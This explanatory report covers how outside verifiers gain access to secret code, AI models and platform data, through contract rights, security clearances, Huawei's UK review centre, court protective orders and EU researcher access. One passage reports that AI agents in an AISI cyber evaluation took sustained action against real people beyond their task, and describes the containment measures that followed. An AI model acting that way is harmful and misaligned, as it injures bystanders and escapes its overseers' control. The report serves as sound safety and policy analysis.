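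DoD and NASA penalize misuse differently. Under DoD's agreement, a recipient who misuses the code must cover the government's losses from any claim, and the owner can sue the recipient directly for damages. NASA's clause lets the agency terminate the reviewer's contract or bar the company from government work, but gives the owner no comparable right to sue. NASA argued in 2003 that its approach would protect small businesses at least as well as the agreements it replaced. The clause does save them paperwork, but without an agreement of its own to enforce, a company depends largely on NASA to act.

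### How NASA gets the source code

NASA's *SWE-042* requires project managers to make developers provide electronic access to the source code in a form that NASA can modify. NASA tells managers to deal with this before work begins, and wants it included in the statement of work, the part of the contract that says what the company must do, and in the requirements for subcontractors. NASA's engineers can then run their own tests and static analysis, an automated search for faults without running the program, and can maintain the software if the original company leaves.

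Access counts as electronic only if NASA does not have to visit the company's premises. Contractors sometimes resist, and some prefer to keep the code on their own website, where they control who sees it. In a 2012 comment on SWE-040, an entry in NASA's handbook, an anonymous reader complained that many vendors claimed to comply by showing the code only at their own facilities.

SWE-040 covers much more than code, including test results, static-analysis results, development metrics and records that trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A supplier can open its own repository to NASA, set up a dedicated server, or hand over storage media at agreed times. The dedicated server contains only the files the supplier puts there, which protects the supplier's other work but makes it harder for a reviewer to notice that something is missing.

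Both entries exempt stand-alone commercial software. If a contractor builds commercial or proprietary code into software for NASA, under SWE-040 the parties must negotiate access to that code in the statement of work. NASA admits that mixing company-funded and NASA-funded code leads to a difficult decision in the contract. It also warns that one version of FAR 52.227-14 lets contractors put proprietary software into the final product, which leaves the agency with less than unlimited rights in the whole product.

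NASA lacked the source code for some of the software its partners delivered for the International Space Station, because the project had not settled access rights in advance. The partners said that handing over the code could expose their contractors' proprietary data, so NASA had to open discussions with all of them about how much code its control centres needed to see to deal with faults in orbit. NASA presents this as a warning to anyone writing a supplier agreement, but does not describe a particular fault that went unexplained or unrepaired as a result. It is therefore unclear how much harm the lack of access did. NASA was also in a weaker position than an ordinary customer, because its partners were other space agencies contributing to a joint project, and it could not simply write its terms into a purchase.

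### One program with three modules

Suppose a company writes flight software for a military satellite. DoD pays for the whole guidance module and shares the cost of the navigation module with the company. The software also uses a commercial math library that the company buys from another vendor. The contract requires delivery of the source code for guidance and navigation, the five-year period has not expired, and everyone involved has any security clearance they need.

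| Who wants to inspect the source code | Guidance module (government-funded) | Navigation module (mixed funding) | Commercial library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government engineers | Yes | Yes | Only if the vendor's licence allows it |
| IV&V company working for DoD | Yes | Yes, under the nondisclosure agreement or clause 252.227-7994 | Only if the vendor's licence allows it |
| Rival bidding for the next DoD contract | Yes, if DoD agrees | Yes, if DoD agrees, on the same terms and only for that purpose | Only with the vendor's permission |
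| University researcher with no government role | Yes, if DoD agrees | No, unless the company agrees | Only with the vendor's permission |

The navigation module may be divided into parts that carry different rights. Suppose the company spent $2 million of its own on a routine that recognises star patterns, and DoD paid $3 million for the rest. If the routine can be separated from the rest of the code, the company may claim restricted rights in it, and DoD gets unlimited rights in the remainder. The IV&V company could still inspect the routine to help DoD oversee the programme, but the rival could not get it to prepare a bid. If both sums paid for the same lines of code, DoD gets government-purpose rights in all of them. The company therefore has a reason to keep the code it funds in separate files and to record the spending on it separately.

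The library is the main gap in the IV&V company's review. The company can trace a requirement through the guidance and navigation code until that code calls the library, but from there it can only supply inputs and check the outputs. Such testing may be adequate for a simple, widely used function, but it could miss a fault that appears only with rare inputs. DoD or the main contractor could have bought the right to inspect the source or chosen another library, but either would have been easier before the contract was signed.

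The government would have much the same rights in the guidance module on a NASA mission. The parties would have to specify its rights in the navigation module in the contract.

### AI models built with private money

These rules give a government much less control over a commercial AI model. Their definition of software covers programs, source code, algorithms and related material that would let someone recreate the software, but excludes databases. It does not mention model weights, so lawyers could argue either way about whether they count as software. The question may not matter much in practice, because a company that builds a model with its own money and sells it to the public can offer the government its usual commercial licence. If the agency buys access through an interface, it never receives the weights and so cannot pass them to a reviewer.

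An agency can still ask for access as a condition of the sale, as NASA does in its statements of work, but the developer may refuse and sell to others. The US government is still working out its terms for such purchases. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported in July that contractors wanted more changes to the draft rule on buying large language models written by the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies. If a government isn't buying the system, it needs either a statute or the developer's consent to get access.

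The funding test might give an agency some rights if it paid to adapt a model. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file. An agency that paid for such a file could claim rights in it, much as DoD can in a separable subroutine, though the file is of little use without the model. Other methods change weights throughout the model, so the publicly and privately funded contributions cannot be separated. Under the rules for mixed funding, the government might then claim government-purpose rights in the whole adapted model. A developer would probably refuse those terms and insist on a special licence before starting work.

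The nondisclosure terms are easier to reuse, because a developer and an evaluator can put them in a private contract. The evaluator could agree to use the information only for a stated purpose, limit access to named staff, destroy its copies and accept the developer's right to sue. But the threats behind these promises would be weaker. Debarment, which matters to a company that depends on government contracts, would hardly matter to a non-profit that has none. Damages are also a poor remedy if stolen weights are worth far more than the evaluator could pay. Contract terms are therefore more convincing for documents and interviews than for a copy of the model.

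Evaluators would also need to change DoD's standard agreement before using it. Its ban on enhancing or reverse-engineering software could rule out white-box work, since fine-tuning may count as enhancement and studying a model's internals looks a lot like reverse engineering. The agreement also protects only the software's owner. It requires reviewers to report what they have received and has no terms to protect their tests.

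## Clearing the people and accrediting the places

A nondisclosure agreement lets the owner of a secret punish a leak after it happens. Governments that share their own secrets with contractors also investigate the people who will see them beforehand, vet the company that employs those people and approve the room where they work. In the United States, most of the rules are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations.

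### Four separate permissions

Clearance is only one of four permissions that determine what a verifier may see, and each comes from a different decision.

| Permission | Who grants it | What it establishes | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | A government security agency, at the employer's request | This person is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level | Reading any particular document |
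| Facility clearance | A government security agency, at a sponsor's request | This company is eligible to receive secrets up to a certain level | Storing secrets on its premises |
| Need-to-know | Whoever holds the information | This person needs this information for this work | Seeing anything else |
| Accredited room (SCIF) | An official acting for an intelligence agency | This room is secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence | Entry by people without the other permissions |

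An employee applying for a personnel clearance fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and may hold interviews, and the agency then decides under national guidelines. The clearance level is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage a leak could do. The employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness. The agency may grant temporary access for up to a year while it investigates. Employers may request clearances only for the people their contracts require, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

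A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the same manual. The company must need the information for a legitimate government purpose, be organised under US law, be located in the US and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of countering insider threats must all hold personnel clearances. A company that wants to keep classified material in its own offices also needs approval of its safeguards.

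For need-to-know, the person who holds the information decides whether someone else needs it for classified work, without an application to a central agency. Even a Top Secret clearance therefore gives nobody a right to browse.

A SCIF is a room for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence about or derived from sources, methods or analysis. People need a separate approval to see SCI, and may normally read or discuss it only in a SCIF. Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, sets the standard for these rooms. An accrediting official reviews the plans before construction and then checks the finished room, including its walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and protection against electronic eavesdropping. Visitors generally leave their phones outside.

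Evaluators in a SCIF cannot send classified questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so the developer has to run a copy of the model on a government-approved system. This protects the government's questions, but the developer may have to let the model's weights leave its own computers.

### Foreign owners and foreign money

Before clearing a company, the agency checks who could control it. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest could direct it in ways that expose secrets or harm classified work. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign interest has. If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding the shareholder from classified matters may be enough. If the shareholder has a seat but not control, the board needs at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director. If the shareholder controls the company,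 a special security agreement can limit the shareholder to a minority of the board. The government may then also have to decide whether giving the company Top Secret, SCI or nuclear-weapons data is consistent with the national interest.

A company can be under foreign influence without having foreign shareholders. The agency may ask it to end a foreign loan or to get less of its income from abroad. A non-profit evaluator that depends on a foreign donor, or on fees from a foreign developer, could therefore have trouble even though nobody owns it.

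These checks may soon apply to more companies. A rule that the Department of Defense (2026) proposed on 7 May would require covered contractors to disclose their beneficial owners and any foreign influence. According to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), the rule would for the first time cover many companies that do only unclassified work, and some would have to adopt protective measures. An evaluator that tests AI systems for the department might have to comply even if it never handled a classified document.

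### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took an average of 243 days in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. Opening the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance took an average of 197 days.

Official figures can look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gives 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret for the previous quarter, but it counts only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The underlying data may also be poor. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruiter's guide, cites a December 2025 Government Accountability Office review that found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

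The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of this vetting, says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described AI making very small decisions and passing them up to a human. The gain had not yet appeared in that quarter's averages. In September, the US cybersecurity agency still had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

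DCSA aims to finish vetting companies within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90 per cent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. But a company can't get a final facility clearance until its key officials have their own clearances.

AI evaluations take much less time than clearance or accreditation. Outside evaluators may get less than a week with a model before its release, so a team that applied for clearances when the developer offered access would receive them about six months too late.

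### What AI developers and evaluators do instead

Most outside testing of commercial models involves no state secrets, so developers and evaluators have made their own security arrangements. The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who attack opportunistically, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority ones. Google DeepMind later used the levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities.

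RAND's levels describe the defences around the weights and don't certify anyone as trustworthy. The main lesson for verifiers is that anyone who holds a copy of the weights needs defences as good as the developer's, because a thief will attack whichever copy is less protected. A verifier who works through an interface has less to guard, mainly login details, notes and results.

METR has published how it guards such material, as of February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or read its answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's code.

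New METR staff go through background and reference checks and practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them about easily overlooked leaks, such as a calendar entry that shows on a meeting-room display. Saying that METR does *not* have access to a certain model can also reveal information, because people can work out by elimination which models it does have access to. Staff log and review slips and near-misses.

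These measures work much like need-to-know, with a modest background check in place of a clearance. METR's SOC 2 Type I certification gives developers some outside assurance, meaning that an independent auditor found its security controls suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over several months. The measures mostly protect developers. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work.

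As a government body, AISI uses existing British procedures for commercially sensitive information and adds its own. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes dividing staff into groups with named lists of members, and using one code name for each company and another for each pre-release test.

Clearing people and accrediting places does not contain the model under test. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor evaluations as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume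 most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers similar tests, including those on models with their safeguards reduced or turned off. It advises testers to give agents few permissions, use login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. A developer has good reason to ask about these precautions before it hands over a model without its usual safeguards. A security clearance does not show whether an evaluator takes them, and even a trustworthy evaluator can lose control of an agent.

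### Three cases that fit badly

The best person for the job may be a foreign national, but non-citizens do not qualify for a US clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the exception, a Limited Access Authorization, which covers one project, goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. The employer needs either an official decision that the information may be disclosed to the person or an export licence, and also needs the endorsement of a senior official responsible for the contract. The person goes through the investigation used for Top Secret and cannot get temporary access in the meantime.

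The exception is for rare skills that a contract urgently needs when no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A foreign expert may therefore be refused, even as the best candidate, if an adequate American can be found. The authorization also excludes intelligence and nuclear-weapons data, so a foreign physicist could not use it to help check an AI model against the nuclear secrets NNSA holds. She could design the test on unclassified examples for a cleared colleague to run, but she would not see the failures she is best able to interpret.

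A small non-profit that a developer invites to test a commercial model usually has no classified contract, so agencies have no reason to sponsor it for a clearance. A cleared contractor can also be a sponsor, and some AI developers may qualify because they do classified work. But an evaluator whose clearance depended on the company it was examining would lose some of its managerial independence.

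An agency has two ways to make this easier. It can request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, if it explains why the need is compelling and formally accepts the risk. It can also take on one of the non-profit's experts as its own consultant and clear that person under its own procedures. The second way spares the non-profit the cost of clearing its managers, but the expert could not discuss the classified part of the work with colleagues, so they could not check it.

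In the third case, the most common in AI, the secret belongs to a company and the state has no claim to it. Information is classified only if the government has determined that national security requires its protection. The government also has a less strict category, controlled unclassified information, but this excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. A commercial model's weights, training methods and incident reports normally fall outside both categories.

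No government clearance exists for access to proprietary AI systems. A Top Secret clearance gives its holder no right to see a developer's code, and a developer cannot have a visitor cleared just for its own reassurance. The developer may take an existing clearance as a sign of good character, but it must still decide whom to admit and rely on contracts and trade-secret law if something leaks.

### Should AI verifiers have a clearance of their own?

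A clearance-like scheme for AI verifiers could fill this gap. An independent body would vet individuals once, keep checking them, and issue a permission that every participating developer accepts. Government agencies already reuse one another's investigations. Each developer would still decide what access a given examination requires, as under need-to-know rules.

The scheme would make it harder for a developer to justify refusing to admit a critic on security grounds if a neutral body had found that person trustworthy. It would also give verifiers a stronger personal reason to be careful, because a serious lapse could end their access to every developer at once.

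Delay is the most obvious objection and probably the easiest to answer. The US system is slow partly because employers can't request a clearance until they have a contract. A private scheme could vet people in advance and keep a pool of cleared people ready, which the US rules forbid.

Who is excluded would depend on the vetting criteria. Hostile states try to recruit people with access to valuable technology, so a vetting body would have to give some weight to foreign ties. But it could assess each person's ties individually instead of barring nearly all foreigners, as governments do with their own secrets. It would also have to keep fees low, or small groups would drop out, leaving the work to large auditing firms.

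Capture is harder to prevent. Developers who funded the vetting body could press it to reject people who embarrass them, and if a government ran it, officials could do the same to people who criticise their policies or a favoured company. Verifiers whose careers depended on the permission might also soften their reports without being asked. The existing rules let an agency withdraw temporary access without giving the person any right to appeal. An AI scheme would instead need published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and appeals to someone outside the body. These safeguards would reduce the danger but could do little about self-censorship.

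The benefit of vetting also depends on what the verifier handles. Vetting is most useful for documents, interviews and training methods, because people remember what they learn from these after they leave. It does much less to protect model weights, which an outsider can steal from an honest evaluator's computer. It is therefore safer not to give the evaluator a copy of the weights.

Another objection is that the findings may become classified if the government takes part. Under US rules, a document that restates or paraphrases classified information must also be classified. If an evaluator uses secret knowledge of weapons to judge a model's answers, the most informative parts of the report may be unpublishable. Nuclear weapons are a particular problem because the legal category of Restricted Data covers "all data" on their design, except what the government has released from the category.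 A model's answer might fall into that category even if the evaluator started with no secret information.

AISI said in 2024 that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security. Before testing, the parties can agree that the government will release a short conclusion, much like the list of warning signs NNSA gave Anthropic. Someone without a clearance still cannot examine the classified knowledge behind the list and has to trust NNSA that the list covers the right dangers.

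## Supervised source-code review at Huawei's UK centre, at software vendors and in court

A company that refuses to hand over its source code may still let outsiders read it under supervision. The best-documented case is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where reviewers searched the Chinese telecoms equipment maker's products for weaknesses. Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. It had won work on a major upgrade of BT's network in the mid-2000s, and other British operators later bought from it.

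### Huawei's money and the government's control

Huawei owned the centre, paid for all of it and employed its staff, who numbered about 40 by the end of 2019. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sponsored their security clearances and could therefore veto appointments. The staff needed Developed Vetting, the level that members of the intelligence services must hold. Vetting typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort in the meantime. In 2017, three recruits failed after starting work and had to leave. The centre moved in 2018 to a new building, which the government approved as secure and Huawei's headquarters separately approved to hold all of the company's source code.

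In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned that this arrangement left Huawei "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to run the centre, according to ISPreview's *UK intelligence committee raises security concerns over BTs Chinese kit* (2013). The National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre. The resulting report, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), recommended that the staff remain Huawei employees because employees had full access to code, equipment and design teams, while Huawei's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. But it also recommended that GCHQ lead senior appointments and chair a new oversight board.

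The board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The members worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if they disagreed. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the yearly programme of reviews. The government paid for an annual audit, in which security-cleared staff from Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring and whether Huawei delivered code and equipment on time, but did not judge the technical work.

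The centre therefore had little financial independence in the National Academies' sense, and its managerial independence came largely from the government's role. Its rules for reporting flaws also limited Huawei's influence. From 2012 the centre sent each finding to NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while operators protected themselves, and it did so in 2019.

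### What the reviewers found

In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, the board accepted that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. Its *Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance". The reviewers could not trace the code they read to the software in use, and some security-critical components from another supplier would lose support before the products containing them reached end of life.

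The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in a year. Its reviewers had also compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base-station software to see whether the company was improving. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six copies, but still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a safe memory function so that it called an unsafe one, which could make bad code appear to follow the company's rules.

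At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented NCSC staff with its process for managing software components and evidence that its engineers followed it. NCSC then picked OpenSSL as a test case and had engineers query the live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones. NCSC learned more by choosing the example itself than it could have from the records Huawei had prepared.

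Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) found limited progress. The number of reported flaws had risen, which NCSC attributed to better reviewing and a few badly written components. Operators had to take extraordinary action over critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's fix introduced another major problem.

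NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and the board said that the defects it knew of looked like poor engineering. The board could not rule out a back door, however, because it did not know whether the code it had seen was the code running in the equipment. Huawei (2019) nevertheless said that the board's report that year confirmed that the company's equipment had no back doors.

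### Was it the same code?

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. To show that the source code matched the binary in British networks, the reviewers needed to obtain all the source code and build tools, build the product themselves, and compare the result with that binary. The board called a successful match "binary equivalence". The two binaries need not be identical, but the reviewers must be able to explain any differences.

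The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and finished sending new packages in 2017, all containing more code than the old ones.

The second obstacle was that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own software. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei and the centre spent much of 2017 getting one product to build consistently, but operators could not install that version because it did not work with the rest of their networks.

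By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds. Huawei was still doing this as a special project for Britain, so NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, so a review of one version could not be assumed to apply to the others.

The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the security of the products in use. This objection is fair when a review finds no flaws, because the missing or altered code could contain one. It is weaker against the flaws that reviewers did find, since they could look for these in the compiled software. In the binary for one base-station circuit board, they counted more than 600 direct calls to unsafe memory-copying functions, about 11 per cent of all direct calls to memory-copying functions. A match between the source code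 and the product shows only that the reviewers read the right code, which may still be bad.

The same question is harder to answer for an AI model that customers use over the internet. Operators had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, so there was an installed binary to compare with. A developer that hosts its own model keeps the only running copy and can change it at any time. Even a matching fingerprint of the weights would not cover the filters and hidden instructions around them. Two ways to supply the missing evidence are attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software it is running, and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer.

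Reviewers made progress on binary equivalence while political decisions reduced the centre's role. In 2020 the United States tightened sanctions, forcing Huawei to redesign products, and NCSC doubted it could still provide enough assurance for some of them. The British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The centre moved to a new Huawei-owned company because the sanctions had hampered its work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that Huawei had matched eight product builds in 2020, as expected, but that a contractual matter had restricted NCSC's choice of products to review. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that the government had published no report since 2021, although work in Banbury continued.

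### Visits to Microsoft and Kaspersky, and Oracle's plan for TikTok

Software companies that run their own review centres have produced far less public evidence. Microsoft has let governments read source code for Windows and other products since 2003. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, it opened "transparency centers" at its headquarters in 2014 and in Brussels in 2015. Officials could inspect code and look for back doors in secure rooms there, but could not take the code away. No government appears to have published what it found.

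Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, announced a similar programme in 2017, after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products. It opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018. Government officials and business customers could choose anything from a briefing on the company's practices to a detailed review of the code. They could also build the software from source and compare it with the public version, which addressed the problem that had held up the Huawei reviewers. But none of these visits is known to have led to a published technical report.

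In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software anyway, because it worried that the Russian government could compel the company to hand over customers' data or send customers a malicious update. Reviewing the current code could not settle this, because antivirus software updates constantly and the concern was about what the company might send later.

TikTok went further in 2022, when the video app, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, proposed that Oracle, an American software company, inspect its code, build the app from it and deliver the result to the app stores. Nobody would then have to check that the finished product matched the inspected code, at least for the app on users' phones. The US government never accepted the proposal. It later told a federal appeals court that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would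 take three years. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with Oracle as its security partner and an investor, so Oracle now has a financial interest in the company whose code it checks. Oracle is not known to have published any findings about the code.

These programmes have mainly reassured customers. Visitors may have found flaws and reported them privately, so the lack of published findings doesn't prove the visits were useless. A company also takes some risk by inviting experts to look for a back door, though not much if they have only a few days and millions of lines of code to read. The Huawei centre was different because its reviewers worked full time for years, operators received their findings directly, and a board with a government chair published its conclusions.

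### Code and training data in American courts

In American lawsuits, a judge can order an unwilling company to open its code to the other side's experts. The reviewers then work under a protective order, which sets out who may see the material and how. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a model order with these main terms for source code:

- The owner puts the code on a secured computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office.
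- The other side must name its experts in advance, and the owner can object to them.
- Reviewers may request printouts of limited portions for court papers, expert reports or testimony, but must do their general reading on the screen.
- The owner may watch the reviewers only to make sure that they do not copy, record or transmit the code without permission.
- People who have seen the other side's secret technical material may not help to draft patent claims in the same field for two years.

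The restriction on watching protects the reviewers' methods, and the patent rule deals with what they remember afterwards. Such reviews can produce public findings even though the code stays secret. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash, the software expert Michael Barr studied the car's throttle-control code in a guarded room. He testified in 2013 that defects in the code could cause unintended acceleration, and an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable. NASA engineers had earlier found no electronic cause. Barr said they had been under time pressure and had wrongly believed that the car's memory could detect and correct errors. However, a lawsuit narrows the search, because each side pays experts to look for evidence that helps its case.

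The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission. The newspaper's lawyers needed to know which articles were in the training data, which was too large to read or print. OpenAI provided two virtual machines, simulated computers that it controlled, on which experts for the Times and other newspapers could run their own search programs.

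On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names. The newspapers told the court that they could not use the recovered files to determine where OpenAI had used their articles, and that their team had to redo much of its work. They had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They had no reason to believe the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had requested the settings change that caused the deletion, and that it had affected only a drive meant for temporary storage.

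On either account, the company under examination could alter the machine that held the reviewers' work. The Northern California rules keep reviewers from copying the owner's code, but reviewers who run large searches also need a protected place for their own programs and results. The newspapers argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data and asked the court to order OpenAI to identify their works. That would have saved them effort, but they would have had to trust OpenAI's search. They also had no technical proof that the data on the machines was the data OpenAI had trained on. In a lawsuit, the main safeguard is that a judge can punish a company for withholding or falsifying evidence.

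The dispute then widened from the training data to the answers ChatGPT had given its users. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted. This requirement ended for new conversations that September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026 despite OpenAI's objections about users' privacy.

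## Researcher access to platform data, by company permission and by EU law

A court can make a company hand over millions of users' conversations, but only once someone has sued it. Academics who study social media rarely have grounds to sue, and for years they could see a platform's internal data only if the company agreed. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, gives some of them a legal right to that data. Most AI verifiers still depend on the developer's agreement.

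### Social Science One

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The next month Facebook agreed to supply data to researchers through a new body, Social Science One. Its founders, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily, placed a commission of senior academics between the company and the researchers. Commission members would sign nondisclosure agreements and find out what data Facebook held, but could not use the data for their own research. Other academics would apply to the commission and could publish their results without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the research.

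The commission had no power to make Facebook release the data, and Facebook took almost two years to do so. It had promised data on the web links its users shared, then decided that ordinary anonymisation would not protect those users well enough. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw unless the data arrived by the end of September. Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links, with estimates of how many people of each age group, sex and country had viewed or shared each one. For Americans, the estimates were also broken down by political leaning.

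Facebook protected the users with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each figure so that nobody can tell whether a particular person took a particular action. In the basic definition, $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one such action, and $S$ is any set of possible results. The release method $M$ must then satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy and requires more noise. Noise that hardly affects the count for a link seen by millions can swamp the count for one seen by a few hundred, so the data were much better for studying popular links than obscure ones.

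In September 2021 Facebook admitted a more serious problem. The dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their political leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published the month before. Facebook apologised for what it called a technical error, which differential privacy had not caused. By then, researchers had been using the data for a year and a half. They had received only totals that Facebook had computed, with no underlying records to check them against. Huawei's British reviewers had a similar problem when they tried to build the company's software and found they had only part of the code.

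### Independence by permission

Facebook, later renamed Meta, worked more closely with academics to study the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended the two professors who led the outside team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. The 17 academics and Meta's researchers ran experiments on users who had consented. To guard against interference, Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the work and comment on it publicly.

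The first papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, Meta showed some users the newest posts first instead of ranking their feeds by algorithm. In another, it removed posts that friends had reshared. Neither change measurably reduced political polarisation over three months, and the people who saw no reshared posts knew less about political news. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside researchers were fully independent and took no pay from the company.

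Wagner partly disagreed. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described the studies as rigorous and trustworthy but did not think they should be a model for later collaborations, because the researchers had "independence by permission". Only Meta's staff handled the raw data. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner also reported that Meta's staff expected the experiments on users' feeds to show small effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Registering hypotheses in advance makes it hard to hide an unwelcome result but does not stop a company from influencing which results come out first.

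In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and other researchers pointed out in *Science* that, around the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation while the experiment on ranked feeds was still running. The study had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was, for a time, unusually good at filtering out unreliable news. The researchers who ran the experiment had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders could not keep the system from changing while they measured it.

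Companies also withdrew permission. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Britain does not yet have a full system of researcher access. After a year's work, a taskforce there concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

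### How Article 40 works

The DSA places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from them. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask the company directly for data already public, such as posts. This route is open to researchers at non-profit groups as well as academics. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that the company keeps to itself, but a regulator must vet them first.

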